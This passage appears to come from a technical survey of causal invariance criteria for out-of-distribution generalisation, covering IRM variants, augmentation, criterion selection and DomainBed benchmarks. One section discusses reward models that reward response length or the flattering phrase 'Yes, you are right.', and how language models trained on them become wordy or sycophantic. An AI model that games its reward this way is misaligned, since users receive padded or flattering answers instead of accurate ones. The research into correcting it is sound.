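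The exception also covers some useful representations. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, consider a label with several yes-or-no causes and a representation that counts how many are present. Suppose high blood sugar alone gives a 40% risk of disease and high blood pressure alone gives 10%. Among patients with exactly one of the two, the risk is 34% in a clinic where 80% of them have high blood sugar, and 16% in a clinic where 20% do. The count depends only on causes of the disease, but the risk it indicates changes with the mix of patients.

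The practical advice still holds, because the best counterfactually invariant predictor can use all of X⊥ and so satisfies sufficiency. But a method that selects causal features to satisfy sufficiency can lose it when it compresses them.

### Why meeting the criterion is not enough

Counterfactual invariance implies a criterion, but satisfying that criterion does not imply counterfactual invariance. In the original Coloured MNIST, for example, colour satisfies independence perfectly even though it depends entirely on the colouring.

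A feature can satisfy the criterion that matches the graph and still change when S changes. Suppose a camera's flash fires at random on half of all photographs, and a feature is 1 when the flash and the room light are both on or both off. The feature is 1 for half of the photographs whatever the light, clinic or disease, so it satisfies independence and separation. But switching the light always changes the feature. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a variable of this form and prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would stay the same if S changed.

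Fawkes and Evans also question how often useful counterfactually invariant representations exist. For discrete variables, they prove that in almost all causal models the only such functions are those that use only inputs S does not affect. If the lighting affected every input variable, only constants would remain. This is a strong objection to the ideal, but "almost all" means all except a set of models with zero volume, and real measurements can have special structure. In the earlier example, a camera added 1 to both a lesion score and the border's brightness, so the difference between the two numbers did not depend on the camera even though each number did. They leave open how far their result extends beyond discrete variables.

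Wang and Veitch therefore call each criterion a relaxation of counterfactual invariance, since it permits the right representation and rules out some of the wrong ones. A criterion from the wrong family rules out the right representation and may increase reliance on the spurious factor. In d-CMNIST, for example, an independence penalty favours colour.

### When an invariant representation predicts well

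If training does find a counterfactually invariant representation, whether a classifier that uses it will be accurate in a new environment again depends on the family.

In the confounded-descendant family, the label probabilities given X⊥ are the same in every environment. The best classifier based on X⊥ in one environment is therefore the best in all of them, as long as training covers the values of X⊥ that occur in testing.

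In the anti-causal family, only label shift can do harm. Within each class the representation has the same distribution everywhere, so a classifier's average loss on that class is also the same everywhere. Its loss in a new environment is therefore

the training average of [p_new(y) / p_train(y)] × loss,

which is at most the training loss times the largest of these ratios. Take the lesion mark and a classifier that fits clinic A, where 10% of patients are ill. Its cross-entropy is 0.25 in A and 0.57 in clinic B, where 30% are ill. The best classifier for B has a loss of 0.45, so using the wrong disease rate accounts for 0.12 of the increase. The rest arises because patients in B are harder to diagnose from the mark. Wang and Veitch think that label shift is often small in practice, in which case an uncorrected classifier is nearly optimal.

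The confounded-outcome family has no such guarantee. U affects the label directly and may change how X⊥ relates to the label. Suppose people who shop for phone chargers want a quick verdict, and find 30% of detailed reviews and 60% of brief ones helpful. Charger reviews are still detailed as often as reviews of other products, so independence holds. A classifier that learned from electronics and books to call detailed reviews helpful is right 70% of the time on both, but only 35% on chargers.

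Some of this damage disappears if U and X⊥ have additive effects. Every kind of review is then 20 percentage points more likely to be helpful for books than for electronics, so the overall rate of helpful reviews shows how much to add to each prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, prove that if effects are additive, the association is purely spurious and label frequencies are the same in training and testing, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one in testing.

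All of these conclusions assume that U is not a common cause of X⊥ and Y. Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden causes usually do affect both the inputs and the label. When such a cause shifts, label frequencies, input frequencies and the relation between input and label can all change, and neither separation nor sufficiency need hold for the inputs. In one of their simulations, the label rises with the input within each environment, but linear regression on the pooled data predicted that it falls. IRM and V-REx gave similar results. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, corrected the direction. A model given these statistics learns to adjust to its environment instead of ignoring it, so it needs a batch of inputs from the new environment.

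### Reweighted IRM

Standard IRM, which requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, suits the confounded-descendant family. In the anti-causal family, usually no representation meets this requirement, because the best classifier changes with the label frequencies.

Wang and Veitch remove this obstacle by choosing reference label frequencies P₀ and giving each example with label y from environment e the weight

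P₀(y) / P_e(y).

Reweighted IRM, which they call g-IRM, then applies the IRM condition to the weighted losses. Write ℓ(y) for a classifier's average loss on examples with label y. Under separation, ℓ(y) is the same in every environment. The weighted loss is therefore

sum over y of P₀(y) × ℓ(y),

which does not depend on e, so the same classifier is best everywhere. Any representation that satisfies separation thus passes the reweighted test, whatever the reference frequencies.

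Wang and Veitch tested both versions on the two-bit form of Coloured MNIST. The digit matched the label 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time in the four training environments and 10% in the test environment. To create an anti-causal problem, they set the share of label 1 to 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% in training and made both bits depend on the label. To create a confounded-descendant problem, they used the same shares for the digit and made the label depend on the digit. The test environment was balanced in both cases.

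The table gives the log-odds of label 1 that each method learned. The best rule that uses only the digit has log-odds of 1.10 or −1.10.

| Label that the digit indicates | Label that the colour indicates | Anti-causal, IRM | Anti-causal, reweighted | Confounded-descendant, IRM | Confounded-descendant, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
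| 0 | 1 | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

On the anti-causal data, IRM predicts label 1 only when the digit and colour both indicate it. This rule is correct for 42.5% of test images, whereas reweighted IRM reaches 75%, the highest accuracy possible from the digit alone. On the confounded-descendant data, IRM learns to predict from the digit, but reweighted IRM learns nothing.

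Reweighting fails there because it disturbs the stable relationship between digit and label. Before weighting, the digit matches the label in 75% of images in every environment. After weighting to equal label frequencies, it matches in 61% of cases in the two environments with the most unequal digits and in 72% in the other two. The digit now looks unstable, so the penalty removes it along with the colour.

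Balancing the classes, a routine step that many people regard as harmless, in effect changes IRM from a method for confounded-descendant data to one for anti-causal data. Wang and Veitch report that IRM users often do it without saying so. The difference does not show up in the original Coloured MNIST because both labels are equally common in every environment. The weights are therefore all equal, and one can describe the same data with an arrow from digit to label or from label to digit.

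The anti-causal failure is less clear-cut than it looks because it involves IRMv1 rather than the full IRM condition. As in y-CMNIST, the digit rule has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in these environments. IRMv1 selected a different rule because that rule had a lower training loss, not because the penalty excluded the digit rule.

### Why ideal data augmentation works in every family

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training inputs, such as rotated or recoloured images. It needs no environment labels, so its justification does not depend on the environment's place in the causal graph.

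Wang and Veitch call an alteration label-preserving if it has the same effect as a change in S. Changing the brightness of a retinal photograph qualifies, but changing the number of damaged vessels does not. If the alterations cover every value that S can take, there are two ways to reach the best counterfactually invariant predictor:

- train on the original data, and require the representation to be identical for an input and all its altered copies;
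- train on the altered copies as additional data, provided that the association between S and Y is purely spurious.

Requiring identical representations applies the definition of counterfactual invariance to copies that stand in for the unseen versions of each input. Additional data remove the association between S and Y. If every Coloured MNIST image appears once in red and once in green, colour matches the label exactly half of the time, so relying on it does not improve accuracy in ordinary training.

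An association is purely spurious if the input gives no further information about the label once X⊥ and S are known. This condition can fail when S and the label jointly affect the input. Suppose a lesion is visible only when the light is on. Seeing the lesion then proves that the patient is ill, but a counterfactually invariant model has to ignore it because its visibility depends on the light. Training on altered copies would keep this feature, while requiring identical representations across copies would remove it. Veitch and colleagues use a feature that works the same way to show that the counterfactually invariant predictor need not be the best choice, even for the worst test environment.

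Real augmentation falls short of the ideal. Altering colour can change the label, for example by turning a picture of one bird species into a picture of another. Nobody can list every value of an unknown factor, and networks sometimes memorise the alterations used in training and fail on new ones. Partial augmentation still helps exclude some wrong representations, as long as the alterations preserve the label.

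### When the spurious factor is observed

If S is recorded for each training example, a method can penalise dependence on S directly and needs data from only one environment. Veitch and colleagues studied this version first. Their criteria resemble the earlier ones, with S in place of E.

- If the label affects the input, a counterfactually invariant prediction is independent of S given the label.
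- If the input affects the label and a hidden common cause links S with the label, the prediction is independent of S.
- If the input affects the label and S is linked with the label only through the selection of examples, the prediction is independent of S given the label, provided that the association is purely spurious.

Selection creates an association through a collider. If a data set of film reviews includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent, genre and rating are associated in the data even if they are unrelated among all films.

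The resemblance to the environment criteria is partly a coincidence, because S and E play different roles. If S is the sentiment of a review and E is the website it came from, a prediction made from the text should ideally stay the same when the sentiment changes, but we would expect the quality of reviews to depend on the website.

The penalties use maximum mean discrepancy. A marginal penalty compares the distributions of predictions for S = 0 and S = 1, and a conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each class. Veitch and colleagues tested them with BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

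In their first test, which had a known answer, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and made the choice of suffix correlate with the star rating. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the data are anti-causal. They then swapped the suffixes to measure directly how often a prediction depended on them. With the conditional penalty, the predicted label changed in as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty. The marginal penalty could also make predictions stable, but doing so greatly reduced accuracy.

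The next experiments used sentiment as S, with the star rating as a proxy. The label was whether readers found the review helpful in the causal problem, and whether the product was tagged as clothing in the anti-causal one. Choosing the threshold for "helpful" or the sample of reviews controlled the correlation between label and sentiment, which was reversed in some test sets. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance when the correlation was strongly reversed. The penalty that matched the causal direction gave the most robust accuracy in both problems. On the anti-causal data, a marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

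In a third data set, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "not" are much more common in the contradictions. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the problem is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, with little loss overall, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement.

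These results support the theory better than benchmark accuracy could, because the tests alter S and measure the response. They also suggest that the gap between a criterion and counterfactual invariance is often smaller in practice than in the worst cases of Fawkes and Evans. But the swapped adjectives cover only a small part of what sentiment means, and the researchers partly created the spurious correlations in the reviews.

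### Response length in reward models

Language-model developers have applied the same penalties to reward models. A reward model gives a score r to a response, and learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. A developer then trains a language model to produce responses with high scores. If people preferred longer responses in the training pairs, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model may learn to be wordy.

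Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, treat length as S. They sort responses into 10, 20 or 30 groups by length and minimise

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) + λ × (sum of the discrepancies between the groups' scores),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability and each discrepancy is an MMD. Their unconditional version compares all responses, which corresponds to independence from length. Their conditional version compares preferred and rejected responses separately, which corresponds to separation.

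An experiment on length compared 60 settings of the method with 56 settings of an ordinary reward model, most of which included an explicit penalty on length. Both versions of the method produced language models with better win rates against the starting model. A larger λ also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher.

The unconditional and conditional penalties differ more in a test on flattery. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. After training, they drew 50 responses to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

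The causal graph may explain this difference. Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional penalty from a graph in which the spurious factor, S, influences people's preferences. In this experiment, however, the phrase was added according to which response was preferred, so the label affects S. A reward model that scored responses only on the answer would give high scores to 80% of responses with the phrase and 20% of those without it. It would violate independence but satisfy separation.

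The conditional version was not always better. On film reviews that mention comedy, it reduced a measure of bias from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. The lower bias score is of little use when the model barely distinguishes positive from negative reviews. The unconditional version left more bias, at 12.4, but raised accuracy to 89%.

Requiring independence from length also removes information about quality if length and quality are genuinely related. Hard questions may need longer answers, and careful writers may write more. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary when X⊥ and S share a cause in this way.

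Someone also has to name the spurious factor in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this requirement by splitting the representation in two. The reward depends on only one part, and an adversary with gradient reversal removes information about preferences from the other. They report that the reward model is less sensitive to length and flattery. This result does not follow from the objective, because if length predicts preferences in the training data, the adversary pushes length out of the part that the reward ignores and towards the part that it uses.

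## Choosing a criterion when the structure or the environments are unknown

Matching a criterion to the causal structure depends on knowing that structure. Even then, a single criterion may not be enough, because one data set can contain several spurious factors that require different criteria.

In the earlier example of predicting whether readers find a product review helpful, the stable feature was how detailed the review is. With product type as the environment, this feature satisfied independence but violated separation.

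Suppose the reviews come from an archive that kept 90% of the helpful reviews that had an exclamation mark, 90% of the unhelpful reviews that had none, and 10% of the rest. If exclamation marks were originally unrelated to everything else, 70% of the helpful reviews in the archive are detailed, with or without the mark. If the mark replaces the environment in the criteria, the level of detail satisfies separation but violates independence, because 66% of the reviews with the mark are detailed, compared with 34% of those without. A method that applied the same criterion to both factors would penalise the stable feature whichever criterion it used.

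Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no method with a single fixed constraint can work well under every kind of shift. They also built data sets in which several attributes shift at once, and found that existing methods did worse on these than on single shifts. Their method requires the user to specify how each attribute is related to the label, and derives a separate constraint for each attribute from the resulting causal graph. They tested correct and incorrect constraints, and those that fitted the graph gave the highest accuracy in new environments. The method handles mixed shifts only if the user knows the graph and has recorded the attributes.

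### Selecting the least violated criterion

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang try to do without the graph. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far a representation violates each of the three criteria and concentrates on the one it violates least.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between two variables. It is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between their joint distribution and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only when the variables are independent.

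1. Train the encoder and classifier by ERM, so that Z starts out informative.
2. For independence, compute the HSIC between Z and E.
3. For separation, predict Z and E from the label by regression, and compute the HSIC between the two sets of residuals.
4. For sufficiency, predict Y and E from Z, and again compute the HSIC between the residuals.
5. Give each criterion k, with violation V_k, a weight proportional to exp(−βV_k).
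6. Adjust the network to lower the average loss on the worst half of the environments plus λ times a soft minimum of the violations, −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βV_k).
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 while β rises from 1 to 50. At the end, select the criterion with the smallest violation.

If the violations are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the weights at β = 1 are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so all three criteria influence the encoder. At β = 50, the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.01. Increasing β gradually matters because early estimates of the violations are noisy. In one simulation, committing from the start to the criterion with the smallest violation lowered the share of correct selections from 89% to 79.5%.

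Steps 3 and 4 can give a wrong result when the label is a class. Behnam and Wang prove that the residual test is valid if each variable equals a function of the conditioning variable plus noise independent of that variable, but class labels do not meet this condition. In the blood-sugar example, an ill patient has a label residual of 0.6 with high blood sugar (1 − 0.4) and 0.95 without it (1 − 0.05). The patient's blood sugar can therefore be inferred from either the label residual or the environment residual. This makes the two residuals dependent, so the measured violation is positive even though sufficiency holds exactly.

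### How often the selection is right

On simulated data with three training environments, SaCRL selected the intended family in at least 68% of runs with 500 examples, 89% with 2,000 and 95% with 5,000, whichever family was intended. On confounded-descendant data with 2,000 examples, the rate rose from 71.5% with two environments to 89% with three and 97% with five.

These rates are less informative than they look because the simulated data do not fit the families well. In the confounded-outcome simulation, the environment changes the noise in the label's causes, and the label depends only on those causes. The causes therefore satisfy sufficiency and violate independence, but independence is scored as the correct answer. In the anti-causal simulation, the environment changes the amount of noise in every input, so no linear combination of the inputs satisfies separation.

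In the anti-causal case, both labels are equally common in every environment, so the violation of separation, measured by mutual information, equals the violations of independence and sufficiency combined. Separation can therefore never be the single least violated criterion, and SaCRL can prefer it only if there is a tie or if its kernel measures rank the violations differently from mutual information.

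A second set of tests is more convincing because Behnam and Wang took the causal graphs from published work. They built five benchmarks from three Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. In each benchmark, they picked one variable as the label, used its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects as inputs, and created environments by altering a hidden variable. SaCRL selected the family that the graph implies in 75% to 95% of 20 runs per benchmark. A method that always selected the same family would have been right on at most three of the five benchmarks. However, none of the benchmarks was anti-causal, and the researchers kept only those in which the competing criterion was clearly violated.

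The gap between the two largest weights is a useful guide to how far to trust a selection. In simulations with a known answer, SaCRL was right in 42% of runs when the gap was below 0.1 and in 95% when it was above 0.5. A significance test meant to flag data that fit no criterion worked less well. In a simulation where input and label affect each other equally, so that no criterion holds, the average p-value was 0.18, too high to flag the data. It was below 0.05 for less even mixtures of the two effects.

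### The Coloured MNIST result

On Coloured MNIST, SaCRL selected separation in 92% of runs and had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared.

| Method | Criterion it aims at | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SaCRL | Selected from the data | 45.2% |
| ERM | None | 27.2% |
| V-REx | Sufficiency and independence | 24.3% |
| IRM | Sufficiency | 21.3% |
| CIRCE | Separation | 10.3% |

All five accuracies are below the roughly 50% that a classifier would reach by giving every image the same label. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy in the test environment, so a user without test labels could expect lower accuracy.

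They attribute IRM's score to its enforcing the wrong criterion, but this cannot be the reason, because the digit satisfies sufficiency exactly on these data, as well as separation, and Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% with IRM. It is also unclear whether IRM did worse than ERM. The six-point gap comes from five runs per method, and the standard deviation between runs was above 11 points for both.

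The table also contains direct evidence against the explanation. CIRCE enforces separation, the criterion SaCRL usually selected, but scored 35 points lower than SaCRL. Its 10.3% is about what a network gets by following colour alone. The difference must come from something other than the criterion, such as starting from an ERM solution, giving extra weight to the worst environments or choosing among at least ten random starts.

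SaCRL also did best on three collections of natural images: PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, which combines photographs from four older data sets. Its average accuracy was 64.3% against ERM's 62.2% on PACS, 59.6% against 56.5% on Office-Home, and 78.7% against 74.3% on VLCS. The researchers again tuned the penalty weight on test data, which gave SaCRL an advantage over ERM, because ERM has no such weight to tune. They also kept the pretrained image network fixed and trained only the layers on top. When they trained the whole network, with photographs from PACS as the test environment, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

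On PACS, the selected criterion was separation when the test environment was art paintings or sketches, and sufficiency when it was photographs or cartoons. The significance test rejected all three criteria in every case, so each selected criterion is at most the closest fit of the three.

### When the least violated criterion belongs to a useless representation

A selection rule based on small violations might reward an encoder for discarding all information about its input. When label frequencies differ between environments, a constant representation violates only sufficiency. If training on such data pushed the encoder towards a constant representation, the final step would select independence or separation even if sufficiency were the correct criterion.

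The soft minimum adds a small incentive to satisfy all three criteria. It is about zero when one violation is zero and the other two are large, but it falls to −(log 3)/β when all three are zero. With β = 50 and λ = 5, an encoder that satisfies all three gains up to 0.11 in the objective over one that satisfies only the right criterion. For comparison, encoding the digit rather than a constant lowers the loss on Coloured MNIST by 0.13 nats.

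Behnam and Wang's theorem excludes useless representations by considering only those that predict almost as well as possible in the worst training environment. They argue that, among these, only the right criterion can hold exactly. But this condition can also exclude the stable feature. On the original Coloured MNIST, the best possible loss in the worse training environment is 0.415 nats, which requires both colour and digit, while the digit alone gives a loss of 0.562. The guarantee therefore applies when spurious features add little to training accuracy, which is also when ERM gains least from using them.

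Checking that a feature matters for prediction is easier. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) divides the representation into segments and runs two tests on each. The first replaces the segment with a random substitute and counts how often the prediction is still correct. The second keeps the segment and replaces everything else. A constant segment fails the first test because replacing it changes nothing.

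However, the tests do not distinguish stable features from spurious ones. If a classifier on Coloured MNIST uses only colour, replacing the colour lowers training accuracy from 85% to 50% and replacing the digit has no effect, so colour would pass both tests and the digit would fail them.

### Adding a second representation

Another approach is to combine sufficiency with a further condition that excludes its unwanted solutions. Salaudeen and Koyejo do this in TCRI, with its stable representation Z and a second representation W that may be specific to each environment. The objective is

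α × (loss using Z) + (1 − α) × (loss using Z and W) + λ × (IRM penalty on Z) + β × (dependence between Z and W within each class and environment).

For the second loss, every environment has its own classifier, so W can hold whatever is useful in one environment only.

The last term works because the label is a collider between its causes. Suppose high blood sugar and high blood pressure both cause a disease and are otherwise unrelated. Among ill patients they are usually dependent, since a patient without one probably has the other. If Z contained blood sugar and W contained blood pressure, the term would penalise this dependence, so it favours putting both causes in the same representation. Effects of the disease are independent of its causes once the label is known, so they can go into W without a penalty. The IRM term then keeps the effects out of Z.

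Salaudeen and Koyejo state that sufficiency and their condition together identify all the causes of the label, but strictly there is an exception. If Z is constant and W contains everything, the two are independent and together keep all the information, and Z also satisfies sufficiency when label frequencies are equal. Only the loss on Z rules out this solution, so α must not be too small.

### Using unstable features in a new environment

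Discarding the unstable features wastes information if their relation to the label in the test environment can be learned. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) use predictions from the stable features as provisional labels in the test environment to relearn how to use the unstable features. This method requires unlabelled test inputs, and the stable and unstable features must be independent given the label.

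Coloured MNIST shows why it can work. The digit group predicts the label correctly 75% of the time everywhere. If colour is right with probability c in the test environment, colour and digit group agree in a share

0.75c + 0.25(1 − c)

of the test images. The share in the unlabelled test images is 30%, and solving for c gives 10%. The model can now reverse its use of colour and reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the digit alone. If colour and digit were also related within each class, the equation would give the wrong c.

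*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) applies a similar equation when the label's mechanism changes, so that even the label's causes violate sufficiency. It splits the probability of a label into a part that is the same in every environment and a part that varies but can be estimated from inputs alone.

Suppose 40% of patients with high blood sugar have the eye disease in the training clinics, but the risk is different in a new clinic. The lesion mark still appears on 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If 50% of the new clinic's high-blood-sugar patients have the mark, their risk of disease is

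(0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 50%.

The 80% and 20% are invariant, but the 50% share of marked patients varies. The method uses the mark only to estimate the group's risk. In this example, a patient's own mark would raise that patient's estimated risk from 50% to 80%, but the prediction ignores it. With L classes, the method needs L − 1 effects of the label whose mechanisms never change.

The algorithm searches for suitable variables by trying different combinations and scoring each by its estimated test error plus a penalty. The penalty is large if the average residual of the supposedly stable effects differs between training environments. The estimated error is one minus the model's average confidence, so a wrong combination can score well if its model is overconfident, and only the penalty counteracts this. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

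In simulations with two classes and a strongly altered label mechanism, Goddard and Xiang's method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. They also tested it on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps, polarisers and sensors. The task was to predict whether a lamp's green component was at a low, medium or high level, and each environment restricted the brightness to a different range. Their method did best in all three test environments, but the other methods did not use the unlabelled test inputs. A change in the range of the label is also a form of label shift, for which simpler corrections exist, and a comparison with those corrections would have been a harder test.

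### Invariance within groups of environments

A feature can be stable in some environments and not in others. Suppose the lesion mark appears at its usual rates in clinics A and B, but clinic C uses a different dye that reverses those rates. Separation across all three clinics excludes the mark, even though it is informative in each clinic.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, formalise this trade-off. Their objective is the information that Z carries about the label, minus a separation penalty for every pair of environments. Each new environment adds penalties and removes none, so the best attainable value cannot rise. If separation holds exactly, the information about the label cannot rise either.

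Their remedy is a network with several experts, each computing its own representation, and a router that weights the experts according to the input. Within a class, the penalty compares two environments mainly on the experts that the router uses in both. One expert could then serve A and B, and another C. For a patient from a new clinic, the router has to identify from the photograph which dye the clinic used.

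The weighting is less selective than the description suggests. The weight on a pair of environments is the product of two sigmoid functions of non-negative numbers. With the standard sigmoid, each factor is between 0.5 and 1, so the weight is between 0.25 and 1, even for a pair that an expert hardly serves.

The theorem concerns information in the training data, and an invariance penalty is meant to discard some of that information. If every training environment had its own expert, no penalty would apply between environments, and on Coloured MNIST each expert could rely on colour. Nguyen and colleagues do report that test accuracy under global invariance first rose and then fell as they added training environments. But they kept the total training budget fixed, so adding environments may have reduced accuracy partly because each one received less training.

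### Inferring missing environment labels

All of these methods require a record of which environment each training example came from, and often there isn't one. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes a two-stage method for this case. The first stage searches for the division of the data on which a trained reference model violates invariance most. The second trains an invariant model, for example with IRM, using the inferred environments.

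Suppose the reference model on Coloured MNIST predicts from colour alone, with 85% confidence. The worst division puts all images whose colour matches the label in one environment and all others in the second. Predicting from colour is then 100% accurate in the first and 0% accurate in the second, while predicting from the digit is 75% accurate in both. The IRMv1 penalty on the colour rule is 2.24, compared with 0.015 for the original environments, so a much smaller λ is enough to remove colour. This may explain why *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) found that inferred environments could work better than the hand-made ones on these data. The paper also notes that the approach allows invariant learning from a single training environment.

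The method depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature, here colour. If colour matched the label in only 60% of the training images, the reference model might rely on the digit instead. The first stage would then split the images into two environments by whether the digit group matches the label. The digit would always be right in one environment and never in the other, while colour would be right 60% of the time in both. IRM would therefore discard the digit and keep the colour.

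*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) replaces the fixed reference model with alternating updates, in which the current invariant model helps to improve the division into environments. This makes the result less dependent on the first model, but no procedure of this kind can succeed in general, because Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that learning invariant features from pooled data is impossible without additional information or assumptions.

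For example, a dataset might pool two equally large environments. Two features each match the label in 75% of the pooled examples, and their errors are unrelated. In one possible world, the first feature is right 75% of the time in both environments, while the second is right 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. In another possible world, the features swap roles. The pooled data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any algorithm that uses only the pooled data makes the same selection in both, and that selection is wrong in at least one of them.

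Lin and colleagues learn a function that assigns examples to environments using only auxiliary information, such as when or where each example was collected. Their method chooses the assignment for which separate classifiers, one per environment, most outperform a single shared classifier. It trains the representation to make that difference small.

The auxiliary information has to meet two conditions: the relation between each spurious feature and the label must change with it, and it must add no information about the label once the stable features are known. In the example, the time of day would be enough if the second feature were more reliable in the morning and the first equally reliable all day. Because the method groups examples without using the label, it cannot separate them by whether the digit predicts the label correctly. The two-stage method can do this, and can discard a stable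 feature as a result. The user cannot check the second condition from the data and has to judge it from knowledge of how the data arose.

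## What benchmarks with natural data show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers created the spurious correlation themselves, so they knew which features a model should ignore. With ordinary photographs or medical images, nobody knows this for certain. Benchmarks with natural data therefore mostly measure only accuracy in an environment absent from the training data. By this measure, methods that aim at independence, separation or sufficiency have seldom done better than ERM.

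### DomainBed

Early papers on domain generalisation were hard to compare because they used different networks, data preparation and ways of choosing settings such as the penalty weight λ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software that tests every method under the same conditions. It includes Coloured MNIST, rotated digits and five collections of photographs and drawings: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita (pictures from wildlife cameras at several locations) and DomainNet (objects in styles such as clip art and sketches). The scores below come from the enlarged version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021, for which they trained 58,000 models.

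Each environment of a data set serves in turn as the test environment, and the method trains on the others. Except on the digits, every method starts from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings and repeated the whole study three times. They used three ways to pick one of the 20 models.

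- **Training validation:** set aside 20% of the data from each training environment, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on it.
- **Leave-one-out validation:** for each combination of settings, train without one of the training environments and measure accuracy on it. Repeat this for every training environment, choose the settings with the highest average, and retrain on all of them.
- **Test validation:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, but it gives an idea of how much a better selection rule could gain.

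The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the five collections of photographs and drawings, calculated from their results.

| Method | Criterion | Training validation | Leave-one-out validation | Test validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| CORAL | Independence | 64.6 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| DANN | Independence | 62.6 | 61.1 | 63.8 |
| MMD | Independence | 58.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
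| CDANN | Separation | 62.0 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| IRM | Sufficiency | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| V-REx | Sufficiency and independence | 61.9 | 58.7 | 62.5 |

Only CORAL did better than ERM, by less than two percentage points under each rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average over all seven data sets, but in their leave-one-out results CORAL scored 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

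The low averages of MMD, IRM and V-REx come mainly from DomainNet, where they scored 23.4%, 33.9% and 33.6% under training validation, against 40.9% for ERM. Without DomainNet, every method in the table is within 1.5 points of ERM under the same validation rule. MMD scored 39.4% on DomainNet in the 2020 version of the study, so its later result is probably due more to unstable training than to a fault in the criterion.

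The choice of network mattered more than the choice of criterion. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points.

### How the selection rule can cancel a penalty

On Coloured MNIST, how much a sufficiency penalty appears to help depends on how models are selected. When models were selected using validation data from the training domains, ERM scored 51.5%, IRM 52.0% and V-REx 51.8%. With validation data from the test domain, ERM scored 57.8%, IRM 67.7% and V-REx 67.0%.

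These figures are averages over three test environments, in which colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images. When the 10% environment is used for testing, the validation images have the same misleading colours as the training images. Colour predicts 85% of their labels and the digit only 75%, so training validation favours a small λ and a model that relies on colour. When either of the other environments is used for testing, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled training data, so even ERM should learn the digit. A model that behaved like this would score about 75%, 75% and 10%. The average would be 53%, close to the scores under training validation, so those scores may reflect failure in only one environment.

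Leave-one-out validation does not solve the problem here, because reserving one environment for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. E is then constant, so every representation satisfies all three criteria and the penalties do not favour any representation over another.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They also note that most of the methods can match ERM because some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, make them behave like ERM. A tie with ERM under training validation is therefore weak evidence about a criterion, because the selection rule may have chosen a penalty weight close to zero.

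Information about the test data can also leak into a benchmark that never uses those data for selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that researchers fix the range of settings in advance and may choose a range they already know works on the test environments.

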